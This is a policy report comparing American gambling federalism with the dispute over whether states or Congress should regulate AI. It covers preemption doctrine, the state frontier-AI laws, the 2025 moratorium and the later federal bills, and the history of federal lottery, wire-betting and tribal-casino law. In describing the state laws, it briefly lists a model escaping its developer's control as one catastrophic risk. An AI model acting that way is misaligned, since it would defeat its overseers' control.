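# What gambling federalism suggests about state versus federal control of AI regulation

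## How is power over gambling and AI divided between the states and Washington?

States have most of the power over gambling, and each decides whether to allow lotteries, casinos or sports betting. Authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is unsettled. State legislatures have passed more than 350 AI laws since the start of 2024, Congress has passed no general one, and President Donald Trump and some members of Congress want to stop the states from going further. The states and Washington have disputed control of gambling for more than a century, a contest this report calls gambling federalism, and people on both sides of the AI dispute now repeat several of its arguments. The same few constitutional rules govern both subjects.

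### State power and federal power

Police power is a state's general authority to make laws for health, safety, morals and welfare. States use it to license doctors, inspect restaurants and ban slot machines. Morals were central to the traditional police power, according to *Good Governing* (2024), a book on its history in the American states, and most gambling law falls under the police power for that reason. States have this power without Washington granting it. Under the Tenth Amendment, the states or the people keep every power that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states.

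The federal government has no general police power, as the Center for the Study of Federalism notes in *Police Power* (2006). Congress needs a power granted by the Constitution to act, and when it regulates business it usually relies on its power over commerce among the states. Judges once read that power narrowly. Around 1870, according to Justia's *Federal Police Power*, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on dangerous lamp oil could apply only in places such as the District of Columbia, where Congress has exclusive authority, because the sale of oil inside a state was that state's business. Modern courts read the commerce power far more broadly, and Congress can also tax and attach conditions to its spending. Congress can clearly regulate a betting app or a chatbot with customers in forty states.

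Two governments can therefore regulate the same firm, and their rules sometimes conflict. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause resolves these conflicts by making federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requiring state judges to follow it. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, even a popular or long-standing one.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service legal primer for members of Congress, divides it into express preemption, which Congress writes into the statute, and implied preemption, which judges infer from the statute's structure and purpose. Implied preemption covers field preemption and conflict preemption. Some invented laws on electric scooters show the differences.

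Express preemption is the simplest kind of preemption. Suppose Congress passes a scooter act that explicitly bars states from setting their own top speeds. Ohio's limit of twelve miles an hour would then be invalid.

Under field preemption, a federal act can displace state law even without that sentence. If the act instead created a federal scooter agency to license every maker, approve every design and punish every breach, a judge might conclude that federal rules occupy the whole subject and leave the states no room. Ohio's own scooter licence would then be invalid, even if it merely repeated the federal one. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2012, when it struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break a federal registration rule for immigrants. It has also treated nuclear safety, aircraft noise and locomotive equipment as occupied fields.

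Conflict preemption overrides a state law that cannot work together with a federal one, even if Congress has not occupied the field. If a federal rule requires a white headlamp on every scooter and Ohio requires an amber one, no maker can obey both. Courts call this impossibility, and the Supreme Court has found it even where a company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market. A state law can also be preempted because it is an obstacle to a federal goal. Suppose Congress lets makers choose between two kinds of brake because it wants both in use until engineers know which is better, and Ohio then requires one of them. A maker could obey both laws by fitting the brake Ohio requires, but Ohio's law would defeat Congress's purpose in allowing the choice.

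The categories overlap in practice. Congress often adds a savings clause, a provision meant to protect certain state laws from preemption, but courts can still find those laws preempted. In 2000 the Supreme Court considered a federal car-safety statute that had both a preemption clause and a savings clause for lawsuits under state common law, the law that judges make case by case. The Court held that the preemption clause did not cover a suit against a carmaker, partly because of the savings clause, but that the suit was still barred because it conflicted with federal objectives. A bill that spares a list of state AI laws could still displace some of them in the same way.

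The presumption against preemption favors the states. Under it, courts do not read a federal statute to displace traditional state powers unless Congress was clear. The Supreme Court's 1947 standard requires the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress." States cannot count on the presumption, because the Court has called it a cornerstone of its approach but has also decided a string of preemption cases without mentioning it. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, but one still applies the presumption even then to subjects that states have historically regulated. The Court has also declined to apply it in areas the federal government has long regulated, such as shipping. Gambling is plainly a traditional state subject, but AI is harder to classify. A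 state law on how insurers use AI concerns insurance, which states have regulated for generations, while a law on how a company trains its models has no long history at either level.

Under the anticommandeering rule, Congress may regulate people and firms, but it may not order states to pass, keep or enforce laws. For example, Congress could impose a national speed limit on scooter makers that displaces Ohio's, but it could not order Ohio's legislature to adopt one or Ohio's police to enforce it.

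### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

When Congress sets a rule, it also decides whether states may adopt stricter ones. Suppose it sets a national minimum age of 18 for buying a lottery ticket. If the rule is a floor, Nebraska may still require buyers to be 21. If it is a ceiling, Nebraska must let 19-year-olds play.

Federal law includes both floors and ceilings. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a good model of a floor, since states may adopt stronger protections than the federal baseline. Vehicle pollution is an exception. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967 and let only California, which had acted first, seek a waiver. With nutrition labels, Congress allowed the states to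 enforce the national rules but not to change them. Business groups tend to favour ceilings because a floor obliges a company to meet the minimum without protecting it from stricter rules, according to ChangeLab Solutions' *Preemption*, a guide for public health advocates.

A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing laws on a subject for a set period. Unlike a ceiling, it need not come with a federal rule. In the lottery example, if Congress barred states from enforcing any age limit for five years and set no age of its own, a shop could sell tickets to twelve-year-olds. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has displaced state law on a new technology, it has typically put a federal rule in its place, and that working out the federal rule often helped legislators see which state powers to displace. AI proposals have taken both forms. The moratorium that the Senate rejected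 in July 2025 would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them. A House draft of June 2026 would pair a three-year bar on state laws about model development with federal duties for large developers, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### Gambling law and AI law

States regulate most gambling. They license casinos, run lotteries, set betting taxes and prosecute illegal games, and their rules vary widely. Utah bans all gambling, while Nevada has had legal sports betting for decades. Federal statutes mainly cover casinos on tribal land, which involve compacts (agreements between a state and a tribe), and bets or payments that cross state lines. A 1992 federal statute also kept most states from authorising sports betting until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018. States then quickly adopted different rules. By 2019, according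 to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rhode Island allowed sports bets in person at two casinos, West Virginia also allowed them online, and Pennsylvania charged operators a one-time fee of $10 million and took 36 percent of their revenue.

Congress has passed targeted AI provisions but no comprehensive statute, and no law gives an agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, according to a Congressional Research Service report summary that the blog The Weaker Party reposted as *From CRS* (2026). The states have filled much of the gap. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 107 state AI laws in 2024 and 159 in 2025. Its director, Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted another 109 in 29 states by 1 July 2026, slightly behind the previous year's pace.

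Many of the laws in those totals regulate very little. In 2024, sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research. Most of the rest concern a particular use, such as fake sexual images, political advertising, insurance decisions or chatbots that act as companions. Laws on the companies that build the models are rarer. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins described conflicting state rules on model development as a plausible threat that had not yet arrived. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

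Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differing state AI laws to survive this change and a federal standard to become possible.

### Why compare them

Betting apps and AI services are both online businesses that would like to offer one product nationwide but face different rules in each state. Both industries also raise a mix of moral and financial concerns for legislators. Legislators worry about gambling addiction and the corruption of sport, but they also want betting taxes. With AI, they worry about children's conversations with chatbots, yet for many years they offered tax breaks to attract the data centers it runs on.

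Washington has tried to stop the states from acting on both gambling and AI, and in both cases federal politicians have objected to a "patchwork," meaning differing state rules that a national business must follow at once. After the 2018 ruling, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah wanted federal minimum standards for sports betting and warned of a "patchwork race to the regulatory bottom." In November 2025 Trump demanded one federal standard for AI instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Hatch thought the states would regulate betting too weakly, while Trump thinks they regulate AI too heavily.

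The gambling analogy can suggest what to expect, but it cannot prove that AI will follow the same course, and how well it fits depends on the part of AI in question. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on economic theory that would assign each subject to the most local government able to manage it and bear the full effects of its own rules. On that view, state rules suit markets that differ from place to place, and national rules suit industries with large economies of scale. Mortgage screening systems seem to fit state rules. Training a large model seems to fit national rules, because developers pay the large cost once and the model can then serve everyone. Sports betting has features of both kinds of market.

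The comparison between gambling and AI uses four tests: legality, patchwork cost, race to the bottom and experimentation. Legality concerns what the Constitution and existing statutes allow Congress and the president to do to state law. Gambling offers a Supreme Court decision on a federal freeze and a live dispute over whether federal regulators have displaced state betting law. Patchwork cost is central to the technology industry's case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, argues that varying definitions, duties and enforcement standards raise compliance costs and make new products harder to develop (CCIA, 2026). Betting operators have worked under such conditions for years, so their experience can give some idea of how large these effects are.

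A race to the bottom happens when states weaken their rules, one after another, to win or keep business and revenue. If it happened in gambling, where the revenue is large and easy to count, that would strengthen the case for at least a minimum federal standard for AI. The states' best argument for being left alone is that they can experiment. One state tries a rule, others watch, and the harm from bad ideas stays limited. But this only helps if legislators look at the results and change course. Sports betting is about as good a test of whether they do as American law offers, because dozens of states have legalised it on different terms since 2018.

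## What would the proposals to override state AI laws do?

Since May 2025, members of Congress and the president have tried to override state AI laws with measures ranging from a ten-year halt on nearly all state AI regulation to a bill confined to catastrophic risk. The effect of each measure would depend on what the state laws require.

### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate frontier developers in similar ways. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone build a biological weapon,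 carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks and protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and penalties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

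| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |

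California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current ownership records on file with the state. The annual Illinois audits will start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

These rules are light. Bullock (2026), a researcher who studies catastrophic AI risk, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers the required headings but contains very little. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework describes its precautions in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more.

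Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead addressed discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required both the makers and the users of those systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. After businesses objected, the legislature delayed the act and then replaced it with SB 189 in 2026. Bullock describes the new law as less onerous and friendlier to business, but still expects that a federal ban on state regulation of AI development would displace it.

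Most other state AI laws cover one use. Since August 2025 Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Utah requires companies that run mental-health chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a person, and bars the companies from selling users' health data. Tennessee protects people's voices against AI imitation. Texas, as Bullock notes, forbids companies to build AI meant to make child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

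California also has two disclosure laws that became targets in Congress. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the broadest override on 22 May 2025, as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or otherwise "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that ease the use of AI, general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. States could therefore have kept prosecuting people for making criminal deepfakes, but the Illinois therapy ban, which relies on civil fines, would probably have lapsed. The override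 included no federal rules to replace the suspended state laws.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a process that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but excludes provisions that are not mainly about federal money. A direct ban on state AI laws was unlikely to qualify, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on funding. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new money under a federal broadband programme would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz's office said that only the new money was at stake. Democrats on the committee read the text as also putting at risk the programme's existing $42 billion, which states were already counting on for rural internet connections.

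Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law. Opponents replied that Congress had given no sign of writing one. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the voice law, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on people's likenesses. A day later she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole provision, because even the exempted laws could not place an undue burden on AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

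The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption itself. Even Cruz eventually voted to remove the provision, and many of the 99 senators favoured some national standard. They rejected a suspension of state law with nothing in its place.

### The December 2025 executive order

That autumn, Republican leaders in the House looked for another bill to which they could attach an override. They considered the annual defence bill but dropped the idea in early December. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one directs federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways.

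The order tells the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It tells the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs. It criticises only Colorado's law by name, on the grounds that the law may force AI models to produce false results. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

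Two independent regulators also received assignments. The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission is to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs. Whether either agency has the power to override state laws is a separate legal question.

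Trump also asked White House staff to draft a proposal for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and the states' own purchase and use of AI. The White House thus accepted that some state AI laws would survive, which the House of Representatives had largely refused to do seven months earlier.

### The Great American AI Act

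On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before anyone introduces it as a bill. According to Bullock, both compromised. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium but now accepted real federal duties for developers, while Trahan had long wanted stricter oversight but now accepted an override of state laws. Trahan attributed the change to the AI company Anthropic, which in April had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

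The draft would apply much of the three state frontier laws nationwide, and Bullock notes that some passages come almost word for word from SB 53. The draft's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue cutoff for large frontier developers. Those developers would have to publish and follow a risk framework, and hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that, a stricter schedule than Illinois's. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

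The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the system. Its authorised budget would be $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). States could no longer write the rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules.

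In return, for three years no state could keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States would keep laws of general application, common-law suits, and laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan's staff also distinguished the three frontier laws, which they would "federalize", from AB 2013 and part of SB 942, which they would "preempt". The bill itself makes no such distinction, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the states would lose both sets of laws.

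Commentators disagreed about how many other laws the clause would override. Some read it as covering only the three frontier laws and later ones like them. The law firm briefing *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) concluded that the clause could displace those three and several others. Bullock expected a much wider effect because of two definitions.

The draft defines "development" to include everything a developer does to a model before release: setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The other phrase, "specifically regulating", has never appeared in a federal preemption statute. It is narrower than "relating to", a common phrase that covers any state law with a connection to the subject. But courts often look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down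 a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by writing a rule about training as a rule about sales.

Child safety laws show the difficulty. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates companies that operate chatbots, but if an operator could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat it as a law on development. The Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material is more likely to be overridden. Trahan's staff promised to preserve generally applicable laws on such material, but the Texas ban applies specifically to AI, and Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override it.

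But Bullock worries most about the laws that states have not yet written. The three frontier laws were meant as a first step, and the draft would also block stricter laws that could become politically possible in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as models grow more capable.

The draft quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor into a federal ceiling, and called the override a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it removes, and that many states already do more on child safety and consumer protection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*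 (2026) also reported opposition from industry and labor groups. According to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors responded on 23 July 2026 by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It keeps the draft's sections on catastrophic risk, drops those on jobs, education and research, and rewrites the override.

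The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bar on new state obligations for AI developers in the three areas where the bill sets federal duties: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, laws protecting minors, rules for companies and people who use AI, and control over their own purchases. On this wording, the Idaho chatbot law looks much safer. The effect on existing frontier laws is less clear. The summary refers to "new" obligations but also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Read literally, a ban on new obligations might leave those three laws in force and only stop states from strengthening them. The summary gives no expiry date for the override, whereas the June version lasted three years.

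The federal duties would increase with spending on AI. A company that had trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation with access to the company's unredacted records would continuously assess whether its precautions were adequate.

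The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day. No state law gives officials a comparable power. But federal officials could not use any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

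The sponsors may have had in mind a recent case that was in the news. On 12 June the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock treats the episode as an argument for legislation because, without a statute, officials will keep improvising, with no due process for the company.

Bullock had written that he would accept an override matched to the federal rules that replaced state laws, and the July bill comes close to that. Some critics changed their position. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported the bill because the narrower clause answered its central concern, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, praised the narrower clause and the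 audit provisions but asked for further improvements. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

### The proposals by type

The table sorts the proposals by how they would work. A freeze here is a moratorium with no federal rules behind it.

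| Type | Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal rules in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | House moratorium, May 2025 | Would have halted most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Funding condition | Senate version, June 2025 | Would have halted AI laws in states that took the money | None |
| Executive action | Trump's order, December 2025 | Repeals nothing; uses lawsuits, grant conditions and agency rules | Possible disclosure standard |
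| Ceiling | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Would displace laws on model development for three years | Risk frameworks, reports, audits |
| Ceiling | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties on three catastrophic-risk subjects | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |

The executive order is also partly a funding condition, since it uses the same broadband programme that the Senate had tried to use. None of these proposals sets a federal minimum that states could exceed. Congress could create one by passing the FRONTIER Act's federal duties without its override of state laws, and California could then go further. But the override is what Republicans gain from the deal, and Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption.

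The 1992 federal law that kept most states from authorising sports betting was also a freeze, because Congress stopped the states without writing national rules for sportsbooks. What happened to that law is therefore most relevant to the House moratorium and much less relevant to the two ceilings.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of a national standard now argue less for removing regulation than for centralizing it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, asks for uniform safety standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stresses that start-ups would be left alone. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the American Action Forum, a conservative policy group,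 makes the economic case that consistent national rules reduce fragmentation and support innovation.

Bullock also argues for federal rules on grounds other than compliance costs. Illinois will let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and its law requires only that auditors be competent and follow accepted standards. Auditors who compete for clients will have a reason to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of those who fail. Illinois has neither the explicit rulemaking power nor the staff to do this for companies based in California. If advanced models become a serious national security problem, the federal government will have to deal with them anyway, and it needs years to build the expertise.

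Opponents answer that federal capacity is useful only if someone uses it. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Carson argues that for two decades state legislators have acted on technology while Congress stalled. On frontier AI, though, states have been more cautious than that suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS covering the period to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that those which passed mostly mirrored what companies already did.

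That finding weakens the claim that states are burdening frontier developers, and with it the case for overriding them quickly. It also suggests that a federal law modelled on the state ones would take little protection away from the public at first. The dispute is mostly about later years. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so a federal ceiling based on 2026 standards could last long after the models have changed. The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this. The Commerce Department could set and update minimum requirements for company frameworks, but for the size thresholds, Trahan's summary mentions only a power to raise them, which would reduce the number of companies covered. An expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject, as Trahan's staff argued when they defended the three-year limit in June.

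### Where Congress stands in December 2026

No override has become law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. The entry *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on LegiScan, a legislative tracker, listed no further action as of early September. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

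On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Democrats would hold majorities in both chambers of the new Congress, which Smith and two co-authors think could bring tougher oversight. Democrats could ask for a narrower override or a federal floor, but Trump can veto any bill, and he has asked Congress for preemption in his own order. A compromise would probably have to give companies some protection from state rules in exchange for federal duties, as the FRONTIER Act would. Meanwhile, SB 53 remains in force in California, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new members take office.

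## How has the federal role in gambling changed since the nineteenth century?

Federal gambling law grew as Congress responded to one problem after another. In *The Development of the Federal Law of Gambling*, Blakey and Kurland (1978) counted more than fifty provisions that affect gambling and found that these had several separate histories. At different times Congress has helped states enforce their bans, told them to bargain with tribes, protected legal bets that cross state lines, and forbidden states to legalise sports betting.

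### Lotteries and the mail

Early Americans hardly thought of lotteries as gambling. From colonial times to the 1830s, respectable citizens ran them and bought tickets, and the proceeds paid for streets, wharves and public buildings. Fraud and corruption then turned the public against lotteries, and one state after another banned them, usually in its constitution.

State lottery bans were hard to enforce. The Supreme Court had held in 1819 that a state could not revoke a charter it had granted, so existing lotteries could continue. The Court later removed that protection, reasoning that no state may bargain away its power to protect public morals. But states still had no authority over lottery companies in other states or over the federal mail that delivered the tickets.

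After 1878 the only legal lottery in the country belonged to the Louisiana State Lottery Company, which had obtained a 25-year monopoly in 1868 in return for paying the state treasury $40,000 a year. 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Lottery* describes legislators who introduced bills against the monopoly and withdrew them after receiving a cash "contribution." Most of the company's customers lived outside Louisiana. Representative Moore, who wanted Congress to shut the company down, said in 1890 that it took in $30 million a year, 93 percent of it from out of state. The total may be too high, since 64 Parishes puts yearly sales in the 1880s at nearly $23 million, but the historian Jonathan Cohen gives a similar out-of-state share, about 90 percent, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The federal government typically left gambling to the states* (2026).

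In 1884, a Senate committee found that 35 of the 38 states banned all lotteries. Supporters of a federal law could therefore say they were helping nearly every state carry out its own policy. Opponents saw a dangerous precedent. Representative Hays argued that if Congress could use its control of the mails to defeat Louisiana's lawful choice, a state "might as well go out of business." President Benjamin Harrison sided with the supporters in his *Message to Congress Requesting Legislation Empowering the Post-Office Department to Purge Mails* (1890), describing citizens of other states as "powerless to apply legal remedies" and predicting that the lottery companies could hardly exist without the mails.

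Within two months, Congress passed the 1890 act, which banned newspapers with lottery advertisements from the mail and let the Postmaster General send back registered letters addressed to suspected lottery agents. Business at the New Orleans post office fell by a third, according to Blakey and Kurland, and 64 Parishes reports that the company lost 90 percent of its income. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld the act, and Louisiana's voters refused to extend the lottery. Its backers tried again from Honduras, using private express companies instead of the mail, so in 1895 Congress made it a crime to bring lottery tickets into the country or carry them across state lines by any means.

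Neither act ordered Louisiana to do anything. The state could still license a lottery for its own residents, although few lotteries could make much money that way.

The 1895 act reached the Supreme Court in *Champion v. Ames* (1903). Prosecutors accused C. F. Champion of conspiring to ship tickets for a Paraguayan lottery from Dallas to Fresno by Wells Fargo. Champion's lawyers argued that carrying lottery tickets was not commerce, that the power to regulate commerce did not include the power to prohibit it, and that the Tenth Amendment left the matter to the states. The justices heard the case three times and upheld the act by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that carrying lottery tickets between states is commerce because people buy and sell the tickets, and that Congress could ban them from interstate trade as it already banned diseased cattle. Harlan stressed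 that Congress had left sales within a single state alone and had "only supplemented the action of those states" that banned lotteries.

Chief Justice Melville Fuller, writing for the four dissenters, objected that current views of the public interest could not expand Congress's power over commerce. The objection had some force, because if Congress could ban lottery tickets from interstate commerce to protect morals, it could ban other things too, and Harlan declined to say where the limit lay. Blakey and Kurland conclude that the Court created a federal police power. In practice, Congress has since been able to protect morals and safety by regulating trade between states.

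The lottery acts remain law, but state policy has changed. New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery in 1963, partly because its constitution forbids a progressive income tax, and a dozen states had followed by the mid-1970s. Congress had written the acts to help the states, but they now kept state lotteries from advertising by mail or radio, and ordering tickets from an out-of-state printer could be a federal crime. In August 1974 Attorney General William Saxbe sent the governors of the lottery states a telegram warning of possible criminal violations, then gave Congress 90 days to change the law.

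Congress quickly exempted state-run lotteries, but it continued to protect states that had none. A radio station could advertise the lotteries of its own state and neighbouring states, but only if its own state ran one. Blakey and Kurland pointed out that a Massachusetts station could therefore promote New Hampshire's lottery but not Maine's, because Maine and Massachusetts do not share a border. They also noted that a Virginia station could promote none, because Virginia had no lottery, even though many of the station's listeners lived in Maryland, which did.

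### Bookmaking by telephone

By 1961 bookmakers were doing much of their business by telephone and telegraph, and Attorney General Robert F. Kennedy believed that illegal betting was the main source of money for organised crime. At his urging, Congress passed the Wire Act that year to help states enforce their own gambling laws and to cut off that money. The act makes it a crime for anyone in the business of betting to send bets across state lines over a wire, such as a telephone line. Ordinary bettors are exempt. Businesses may still send information that helps people bet, such as odds, between two states where betting on the event is legal.

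A companion law, the Travel Act, follows state policy more closely. It punishes interstate travel on behalf of a gambling business only if the business breaks federal law or the law of the state where it operates. The same trip could therefore be a federal crime for a bookmaker in Ohio but lawful for a casino manager in Nevada.

The Wire Act has no matching exception for bets. In 1968, a federal appeals court rejected defendants' argument that wiring wagers into Nevada should be lawful because punishing it would defeat Nevada's policy without helping any other state enforce its own. The court reasoned that such an exception would let Nevada defeat the policies of every state that banned betting. It also held that Congress had its own independent policy against gambling businesses that used interstate channels. The ruling is a reason not to read federal gambling law purely as a service to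 the states. The Wire Act's restriction on bets also helps explain why betting companies now take each sports bet within a single state.

It is hard to say how much the 1961 laws reduced illegal gambling. Kennedy told Congress in 1963 that it had fallen sharply, but he had campaigned for the laws, and nobody could measure the trade well enough to check. A federal commission put illegal wagers in 1974 at between $5 billion and $39 billion. Prosecutors brought 319 cases under three of the main gambling statutes in 1973 and won convictions in 56 percent of them, compared with 75 percent for federal crimes as a whole.

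### Bargaining over tribal casinos

Native American tribes govern their own land, and state law generally does not apply there unless Congress authorizes it. In the 1980s the Cabazon and Morongo bands, two small tribes in Riverside County, California, ran bingo halls open to the public. California allowed bingo only for charity and capped the prizes, and tried to enforce those limits on the reservations.

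In *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled for the tribes by six votes to three. Congress had given California power to enforce its criminal prohibitions on tribal land, but not its regulations. California ran a lottery and permitted bingo, card rooms and bets on horse races, so the Court concluded that the state regulated gambling rather than prohibiting it. The decision left states to choose between banning a type of gambling for everyone and permitting it with little say over how tribes ran it.

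Congress responded in 1988 with a compromise, the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, which sorts games into three classes:

| Class | Games | Who controls them on tribal land |
|---|---|---|
| I | Traditional games and social games for small prizes | The tribe alone |
| II | Bingo, and card games in which players bet against one another | The tribe, with oversight from a federal commission |
| III | Everything else, including slot machines, casino table games and sports betting | The tribe and the state, under a compact |

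A tribe can offer Class III games only if the state permits such games and has signed a compact with the tribe (Saunders, *Bad Bets*, 2026). A compact typically settles which games a casino may offer, who inspects it and what payments the state receives. The federal Interior Department must approve the compact.

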